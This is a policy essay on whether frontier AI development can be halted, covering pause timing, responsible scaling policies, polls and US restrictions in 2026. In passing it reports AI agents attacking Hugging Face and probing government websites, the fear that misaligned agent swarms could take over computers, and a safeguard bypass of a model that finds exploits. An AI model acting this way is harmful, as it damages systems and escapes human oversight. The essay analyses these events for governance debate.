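In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the review behind Epoch AI's summary, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) judged it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They made this related forecast when there was far less evidence to go on.

They did take the possibility seriously. They thought governments could enforce restrictions on training runs above about 10<sup>27</sup> operations for some time, because training a frontier model requires so much equipment that governments can find and regulate it. Copyright law could cut off training data. Large, visible failures of AI systems might also scare people into acting.

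Against this, they set the size of the prize. Suppose an AI could do any job a person can, using as much computation as a human brain. A common estimate for the brain is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and at 2023 prices the computing for one such worker would have cost about $15,000. In their simplest growth model, which has no technological progress at all, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

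c ≤ s<sup>10/7</sup> × $150,000,

where c is the cost of an AI worker and s is the share of output that people save and invest. At $15,000 a worker, a savings rate of 20% is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But the price of computing had been halving about every two and a half years, so time would help. A government that believed even a cautious version of this sum would find it very hard to say no.

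They also expected national rivalry to spoil any coordinated slowdown, because better AI could bring an overwhelming military advantage. They thought AI regulation would probably resemble nuclear arms control, which has had some success but hasn't stopped more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They considered nuclear power a poorer comparison because countries have much less to gain from it.

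Finally, they expected training to become so cheap that governments would have to watch ever smaller projects. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible with the energy and data one person uses. Detecting projects that small would require more surveillance than any state has attempted.

The point about falling computing needs has held up best. Erdil and Besiroglu cited estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed every 9 to 16 months, or cut it by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year. Bengio and colleagues give a more recent, higher range for this yearly factor.

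Running a capable model has also become cheap. Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* took an openly available model, compressed it heavily and ran it on a single graphics card with no internet access. In nine hours it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition. Nine months earlier, no frontier model had reached 1% on that benchmark. The competition's winning entries are all open source, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy them.

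But Frieder shrank a model that someone had already trained, so his result has little bearing on whether governments could stop the next big training run. Such runs are becoming more expensive and therefore easier to detect, and they are only now approaching the size at which Erdil and Besiroglu thought restrictions would be enforceable.

The military motive also looks stronger than it did in 2023. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and any defence ministry would want such a system if its rival had one. The economic motive has only partly held up. AI companies have found customers faster than almost anyone expected, but enormous gains across the economy are still a prediction.

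Their main historical example is less convincing. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans because they looked futile. But those machines already existed, and foreigners could see how much money they made. An early halt is meant to stop a technology before anyone has built it, which Heninger thinks is easier. England's failure fits the forecaster's argument better, because it suggests that a government that waits for the demonstration will struggle to control the technology afterwards.

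Erdil and Besiroglu also hold regulation to a harder test than an early halt has to meet. To block explosive growth as they define it, restrictions would have to last for several decades across most of the world. A ten-year halt could fail that test even if it gave people a decade to prepare. When they call this outcome "unlikely", they are judging whether restrictions would last, which leaves open whether governments will adopt them.

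### Most businesses have little to show for it

The forecaster's weakest claim is that AI has already proved its value. It has done so for software companies, but most of the economy has seen much less benefit. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, so many other industries must be well below a quarter. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share had stopped rising.

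Economic growth has not surged either. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, if sustained for a year, would equal only about 0.2% of US output.

On that measure it is still early. The owner of a small factory has read about the Riemann hypothesis but seen no change in her accounts. If a halt let her keep using today's models, she would lose only improvements she hasn't seen yet, so she would have little reason to call her senator to oppose it. There is not yet a broad group of businesses that would fight a halt to protect the profits they make from AI.

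A halt could still fail even if factory owners didn't oppose it, because an AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments will lobby hard against it anyway.

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed flat. Some of that revenue came from software firms that already save money by using AI, but many other customers must be paying because they expect it to help them later. Investors are doing the same on a larger scale. People can resist a halt to protect profits they expect as well as profits they have, so the lack of results outside the software industry is weaker evidence than it seems that there is still time to halt early.

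It may not last either. McKinsey published its survey in August, before OpenAI released Astra, and companies usually need time to reorganise their work around a new tool. If the effect on profits becomes obvious to most businesses in 2028, a halt that began in 2027 would still be early for those businesses, but one that took as long to arrange as the Montreal Protocol would arrive too late.

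## The view that a halt becomes possible only after striking demonstrations

Some people accept that the chance to halt frontier AI development early has mostly passed, and don't regret it. They think a pause would do more good once AI is close to transforming the world, and that governments will agree to one only after AI has done something alarming. Carl Shulman, who researches how advanced AI might change the economy and politics, made this case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

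### Why a late pause might buy more

Shulman says people would use a pause to make AI safe, write rules for it and prevent it from upsetting relations between nuclear powers. He thinks this work matters most when AI begins to automate AI research, because AI would then be improving very fast and might be able to escape human control.

A company at that stage might have two months for safety work that needs six. A four-month pause would triple its time. The same pause ten years earlier would lengthen the preparation by only about 3%. Shulman also expects politicians to be much more willing to act once there is clear evidence of what AI can do.

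Katja Grace's point that nobody can stop AI at a moment's notice applies even more strongly to a late pause, because AI would be improving so fast. If AI research were running at ten times today's speed, each month of negotiation would allow ten months of progress at today's pace. Negotiating a treaty for about two years, as with the Montreal Protocol, would allow about twenty years' worth. Shulman's late pause could therefore work only if governments had settled most of the details beforehand, or were frightened enough to stop first and negotiate afterwards.

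One reader of Grace's post added that AI might by then be flooding the internet with persuasive articles against a pause.

### Whether an early pause uses up the chance of a later one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A much shorter statement in May said that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shulman and the heads of several leading AI companies supported the May statement but not the letter.

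He thought a pause at that point would probably do harm, so he didn't sign the pause letter. If the companies that worried about extinction had been the only ones to stop, the least worried companies would have caught up with them. The careful companies would then have had less of a lead to give up later, when a pause would matter more.

He saw the same problem between countries. Under the letter's proposal, large training runs would have stopped, but everyone could have kept building chip factories and data centres. The United States and its allies led in chips, and if they had paused alone, influence would have shifted towards countries that didn't take part. The race would also have become closer, which tempts everyone to neglect safety.

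Shulman thinks the best outcome would be an international deal that controls the pace of AI during the most dangerous period. His second choice is a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six months or a year on safety. He considers a close race between companies the worst outcome.

He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported, which seemed to him "much more suitable". His objection is therefore mainly to voluntary pauses and pauses by one country, and most of it does not apply to MIRI's draft treaty.

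Even so, Shulman puts an early pause far down the list of things he would ask politicians for. He thought it would infuriate people who aren't worried about AI and give those who are only a small gain in safety. He preferred more research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and rules that let governments see what companies are building, such as a US executive order that made companies report on the training of powerful new models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the government lost one of the ways Shulman hoped it would notice the danger.

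Grace doubts that people have a fixed stock of "pausing credit" to save. She thinks a pause now would make another one more likely. Many people withhold support because they believe a pause is impossible, and a first pause would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind laws, inspectors and experience. She believes that the public strongly dislikes AI but feels powerless to change its course, and that people would demand more once they saw their institutions succeed. She argues that if stopping AI is the most important thing governments ever have to do, they should have some practice before it counts.

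Her readers compared this with Covid. One doubted that countries were better prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, because lockdowns had left resentment and organised opposition. Others replied that a pause in AI research would hardly disturb most people's lives, and that the pandemic had also left useful experience, such as the American programme that produced vaccines at record speed. The first reader answered that doing something once makes it easier to repeat only if people afterwards believe it was fair and worked.

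An AI pause might not meet that condition even if it succeeded, because nobody would see the disaster it had prevented. Another reader worried about a pause that came when the immediate danger was low and let China catch up. He thought an early pause was about as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them.

Others feared a pause would never end. One argued that an agency whose only job was to prevent AI accidents would have no reason to let development restart, and said this had happened with nuclear power. Grace's claim that one pause makes the next easier would only alarm people with this fear. Clear conditions for ending the pause might reassure them, and another reader thought a pause had no chance without them.

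Some of this disagreement comes from treating a company's lead and the public's goodwill as the same thing. A company that stops alone uses up its lead, and Shulman is right that it can't use the same lead for a second pause. But as Grace says, a first pause can increase goodwill if people think it went well. Her argument applies better to an international halt, because nobody gives up a lead in one.

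### Pausing when a test shows danger

A conditional pause is a promise to stop if AI reaches a stated level of danger. It seems to avoid stopping too early or too late. It needs a trigger, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon. It also needs a test for whether a model has reached that trigger, and a response that the developer has promised in advance.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out a version for the whole industry:

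1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and stop similar work too.
4. The developer studies the danger and adds protections.
5. Everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety standards.

Public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or a law could hold developers to the scheme. The 2023 letter, by contrast, called for everyone to stop regardless of test results.

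In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that leading AI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Deciding which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous is hard. Pausing is so disruptive that it should be triggered rarely, but a threshold set too high will miss a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett leave the choice of threshold open.

Anthropic tried a policy of this kind for more than two years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to strengthen protections as its models became more capable, and to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, though not all of them included a pause. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the protections for its third safety level, which mainly guard against chemical and biological weapons.

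The tests were less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that this didn't prove the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments to act, but it found that its uncertainty weakened its case.

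Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. The promise also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. And a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors weren't matching them.

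Anthropic also changed a trigger. Its old policy required it to explain how it had made the risk acceptable once AI could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. The new trigger is AI that can compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. That is much closer to the point when Shulman thinks time is most valuable, so the company can now go further before it has to act.

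Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's new policy, but came to think honesty was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Other observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

OpenAI kept its thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability. In cybersecurity, that includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had to use this threshold on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level.

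Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped part of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold and said it would go on sale soon with extra safeguards.

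OpenAI needed 25 days to determine what a model it had already built could do, and it restarted its biggest run before announcing the answer. Its rules allowed this, because they require safeguards that OpenAI itself considers sufficient and don't require a halt. The July break-in at Hugging Face contributed at least as much to the two-week pause as the threshold did.

Days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards described in its own 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping".

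OpenAI paused again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, and resumed on 1 October (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company was delaying a release and might extend the delay in January, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) says it was delaying training. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently don't mind a short delay, but they might feel differently about a halt with no end date.

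These episodes support Shulman's view in one respect, because companies that had shown little sign of stopping paused work after something alarming happened. But each company paused only some of its work, for weeks, and decided for itself when to resume.

They also support Grace's reply to people who want to wait for clear danger. She says that some models are already somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that waiting until everyone is sure would be much too late. One of her readers, echoing Krueger's analogy of a train in the fog, doubted that a company could stop just before the dangerous model when it can barely measure the one it has. A conditional pause can still help if the trigger is set well below the real danger, but then it becomes close to the early pause that its supporters wanted to avoid.

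### Bostrom's case for hurrying first and pausing later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a conclusion like Shulman's with a different argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care about how long and how well they live. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

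He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and everyone then faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everybody dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance of catastrophe. That holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

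In the next version people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a price, because about one person in forty dies each year. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + k) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)].

Here p is the chance of catastrophe at the start and k is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are m<sub>0</sub> (1/40) and m<sub>1</sub> (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait. Roughly, people should keep waiting while another year of research would cut the risk by more than about two percentage points. The formula gives these delays:

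| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

(The percentages across the top are shares of the remaining risk.) Long delays make sense mainly when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. Waiting is usually pointless if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom adds that people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should usually wait longer. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

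The version of Bostrom's analysis most relevant to a halt divides the wait before wide release into two stages. Until someone builds AI that matches human abilities, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the real one will be like. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help them. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, until the easy problems run out. Under these assumptions, he favors a plan he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is often best to pause for a few months or years between building the system and releasing it widely, and in many cases also to build it sooner than the world otherwise would.

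Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is and tests provide clues. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test four times out of five, so the tests are good at catching only the most dangerous systems. They still help, because people can launch sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures. But Bostrom notes that this works only if decision-makers change their plans in response to the results. Anthropic found that hard when the results were unclear.

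The model's biggest assumption is that people who might be born later don't count. Bostrom found in earlier work that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who gives those people full weight, if the delays make extinction less likely. He says the old and the sick have the most to gain from faster AI development, but not all older people want it sped up on their behalf. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician who fears AI may kill him before he is 65, calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

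Someone who accepts Bostrom's values can still doubt his advice, because it relies on people being able to stop at the end. Suppose a late pause would cut the risk from 20% to 5% but has only a one-in-three chance of happening. The overall risk is then 15%. A slower approach that reliably cut the risk to 12% would be safer, even though it gave up the windfall.

Bostrom gives reasons why the chance might be low. He thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, which he puts at a few months at most. A company three months ahead can't pause for a year without losing the race unless it persuades its rivals to stop too. He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It might come so early that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again, or people who warn of disaster might be ignored and then discredited when none follows.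 He doesn't claim that his models settle what governments should do.

### Preparing to stop without stopping yet

Shulman, Grace and Bostrom would all benefit if the world were able to halt frontier AI development. The employees who signed July's statement wanted a middle course of this kind, preparing now for a possible halt and deciding later whether to carry it out. Some of their employers have said similar things.

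Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the present situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake, according to Quartz (2026). In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. It expected to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Lawfare reports. The frontier companies have also signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In August, US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)). Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

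A company that promises to stop if everyone else verifiably stops doesn't have to act until someone can verify that the others have stopped. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down. A company that was serious about slowing down would fund verification and lobby for the laws that a halt would need. It would also have to deal with antitrust law, which may discourage competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

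Preparation doesn't fully answer Grace either, because governments that had prepared for a halt would still be carrying one out for the first time in an emergency, unless they had practised. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He has in mind a pause near the end of the race, but a version lasting two or three weeks could take place much sooner. Neither side would lose much ground, since both would stop, and they would learn how long stopping takes and whether inspectors can detect cheating. If the trial went badly, some people would conclude that pauses don't work, but governments would find out what was wrong while they still had time to fix it.

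## Whether demonstrations build more support for a halt or more resistance to it

People who want to halt AI development early and those who would rather wait both expect demonstrations to change minds, but they disagree about whether those changes will help a halt more than hinder it. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the answer.

Let D be the amount of persuasive demonstration the world has seen, S the strength of support for a halt, and R the strength of resistance to it. Strength means political weight, so a president counts for far more than an ordinary voter. A halt is possible when S is greater than R.

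Suppose that support for a halt is S = 2 + D and resistance is R = 1 + 2D, where D is the number of demonstrations. Support starts slightly ahead, but each demonstration adds twice as much to resistance as to support, perhaps because it attracts investors faster than it worries voters. From D = 1 onward, support no longer exceeds resistance, and the chance of a halt is permanently lost. Krueger and Aguirre expect something like this.

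Suppose instead that S = 1 + 2D and R = 3 + D. Few people want a halt at first, but demonstrations increase support faster than resistance. Support catches up at D = 2, and a halt becomes possible. Shulman's view is closer to this case.

A more complicated case allows for both. Support S starts as 2 + D and resistance R starts as 1 + 2D, but R levels off at 9, once everyone with a stake in AI is already lobbying as hard as they can. At D = 5, a shock such as a serious accident adds 5 to S. A halt is therefore possible at first, then impossible, and possible again after the shock.

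| D | Resistance grows faster | Support grows faster | Resistance levels off, then a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S 2, R 1: open | S 1, R 3: closed | S 2, R 1: open |
| 1 | S 3, R 3: closed | S 3, R 4: closed | S 3, R 3: closed |
| 2 | S 4, R 5: closed | S 5, R 5: closed | S 4, R 5: closed |
| 3 | S 5, R 7: closed | S 7, R 6: open | S 5, R 7: closed |
| 4 | S 6, R 9: closed | S 9, R 7: open | S 6, R 9: closed |
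| 5 | S 7, R 11: closed | S 11, R 8: open | S 12, R 9: open |

The late chance for a halt is fragile. A shock that added 2 or less to support would not create it. If resistance never levelled off, it would reach 11 at D = 5, and even the full shock would keep the chance open only until D = 6. The chance could also close if people calmed down.

Real demonstrations vary in impact, and a single one can strengthen both support for a halt and resistance to it. Support for a halt also differs from support for a slowdown or for the tools that would make one possible. Most calls for restraint in 2026 were for one of these weaker measures.

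### Most Americans want AI to slow down, and did in 2023

Pollsters have asked Americans about the speed of AI development in many ways. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, collected several of the results below. The others come from Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

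| Date | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | YouGov, for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe |
| December 2025 | Fox News | 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China |
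| February 2026 | Pew Research Center | 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly |
| March 2026 | Ipsos | 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down |
| May 2026 | The Economist and YouGov | 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast |

About as many people wanted AI to slow down in 2023, when it was mostly chatbots, as in 2026, when it was proving famous theorems and breaking into companies' computer systems. The poll questions were worded too differently for small differences in the results to mean anything.

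The Pew and AP-NORC polls asked nearly the same question seven months apart. In between, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast went from 63% to 64%. The share who thought the pace was about right rose from 19% to 27%, but 16% of Pew's respondents had said they weren't sure, compared with almost none in the later AP-NORC poll. The summer's events seem to have persuaded few people who weren't already worried.

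Worries about AI's effects have grown. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, up 11 percentage points from a year before. This complicates the argument that useful AI builds resistance to a halt, because an AI that can do an accountant's work may give her a reason to support a halt even though it gives her employer a reason to oppose one.

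Most people who use AI heavily want more regulation of it, but they are slightly less likely to want this than people who don't use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 adults in June and July whether the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among heavy users, 63% said yes, compared with 71% of non-users. The share among all adults had risen from 65% in February and March to 68%, which could easily be chance in samples of that size. The increase was larger among Republicans, from 53% to 58%, but each survey included only about 500 of them.

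Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. A campaign for a halt therefore can't assume that people will steadily come to dislike the companies that sell AI as they become more familiar with it.

### Slowing down, stopping, and caring enough to vote

Few of these polls included a question about a halt. The closest is the one by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions and had an interest in finding high support. The halt in its question was also conditional, since development could resume once AI was proven safe. Public Citizen notes that 17% of respondents to the same survey thought nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, while another 40% wanted to halt it until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted AI developed as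 quickly as possible.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This fits the Future of Life Institute's result if people dislike an open-ended stop but will accept a temporary one. A government that wanted public support for a halt would probably do better to call it a pause and say what would end it.

The public also seems less worried about China than politicians are. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80%, including majorities of both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI down, while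 only 9% put speed first.

Polls measure how many people hold an opinion, but they are a much weaker guide to how many would change their vote over it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still vote for a senator based on petrol prices. Many people also feel that their opinion makes no difference. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, a majority expected companies to build superhuman AI anyway, and half thought companies would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Grace predicted this kind of resignation, and if she is right, a visible success would move some of these people to active support.

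The best evidence of people acting on their views comes from 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centre construction. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

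None of those votes was about halting frontier AI. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Months earlier, the Annenberg Public Policy Center had found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their own area and 21% supported them, but people often oppose large industrial buildings of any kind near them. A company that loses a vote in one town can also try another.

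The votes still matter for a halt. People who fear for their jobs, their water or their children can form a coalition without agreeing about the danger of superintelligence, and similarly broad coalitions have held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But companies can often satisfy such a coalition without slowing down, for example by paying for the power lines or building where nobody lives nearby.

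### People inside the industry changed their minds

Demonstrations have had a clearer effect on the people who build AI. The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually collected 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the tools and rules needed for a deliberate slowdown, but not to slow anything down yet. Some went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

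Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asking for an actual slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

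His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they could check safety practices during training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

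Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain perhaps a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, without giving up American leadership or his industry's commercial advantage.

Amodei also wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the strongest example of a demonstration creating support for restraint, since a powerful sceptic of the early pause said what had changed his mind. It also illustrates why an early halt found so few supporters in the industry, because people like Amodei didn't think they could use the time.

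Sam Altman agreed with him the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

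In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could benefit the leading companies, especially if they help to write the rules. Their executives therefore have a selfish reason to support pacing, but self-interest would also make them oppose a halt that stopped them from releasing anything better.

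### Who has asked for a halt

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, which would be a full halt to its development (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

World leaders asked for less than a halt when they met at the United Nations in September. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI, according to a *Statement* (2026) by Anthony Aguirre, now president of the Future of Life Institute. A country could keep that promise without slowing AI.

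The next day the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", meaning a slowdown. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better reporting of incidents.

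Aguirre welcomed all this but wanted more. He asked every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This partial halt would target the process that could produce very rapid progress, but would leave companies free to make better medical software.

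People who have called for a halt have had little power to order one, and those with that power have mostly asked for something milder. The milder requests could still help with a later halt, because inspectors and reliable tests would be useful for both. They could also reduce support for a halt, because a worried voter who hears that companies have agreed to slow down may decide that the problem has been dealt with.

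### How the US government blocked two models in June

The US government restricted AI in 2026 without waiting for a disaster. Officials had been worried since Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. In June the company released a successor, Mythos 5, and a more widely available model called Fable 5.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, which supplies most of Anthropic's cloud computing, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both from all users at once. The restrictions lasted a little under three weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available again but restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations the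 government had approved (ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026)).

OpenAI faced similar restrictions without a formal ban. On 26 June it said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers. Trump had also signed an executive order that let federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described companies' participation as voluntary.

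By mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it approved private companies' releases. Technology companies had relied heavily on Trump's earlier hands-off approach, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some now missed the kind of regulation they had faced under President Biden.

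This episode in June 2026 is good evidence that a government can act fast, and that Washington is sometimes willing to interfere with a successful AI company. The government pulled a leading company's best products off the market within days, with no treaty, new law or deaths.

The Mythos 5 case is weaker evidence that governments will halt development, because Anthropic could keep working on better models. The government also kept Mythos 5 available to organisations it trusted. Officials treated the model much like an advanced weapon, which they want to have themselves and keep away from enemies. A government that thinks this way becomes more interested in AI as AI becomes more dangerous. A frightening demonstration can therefore increase resistance to a halt, even though it also frightens people into supporting one.

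### What happened after AI agents misbehaved

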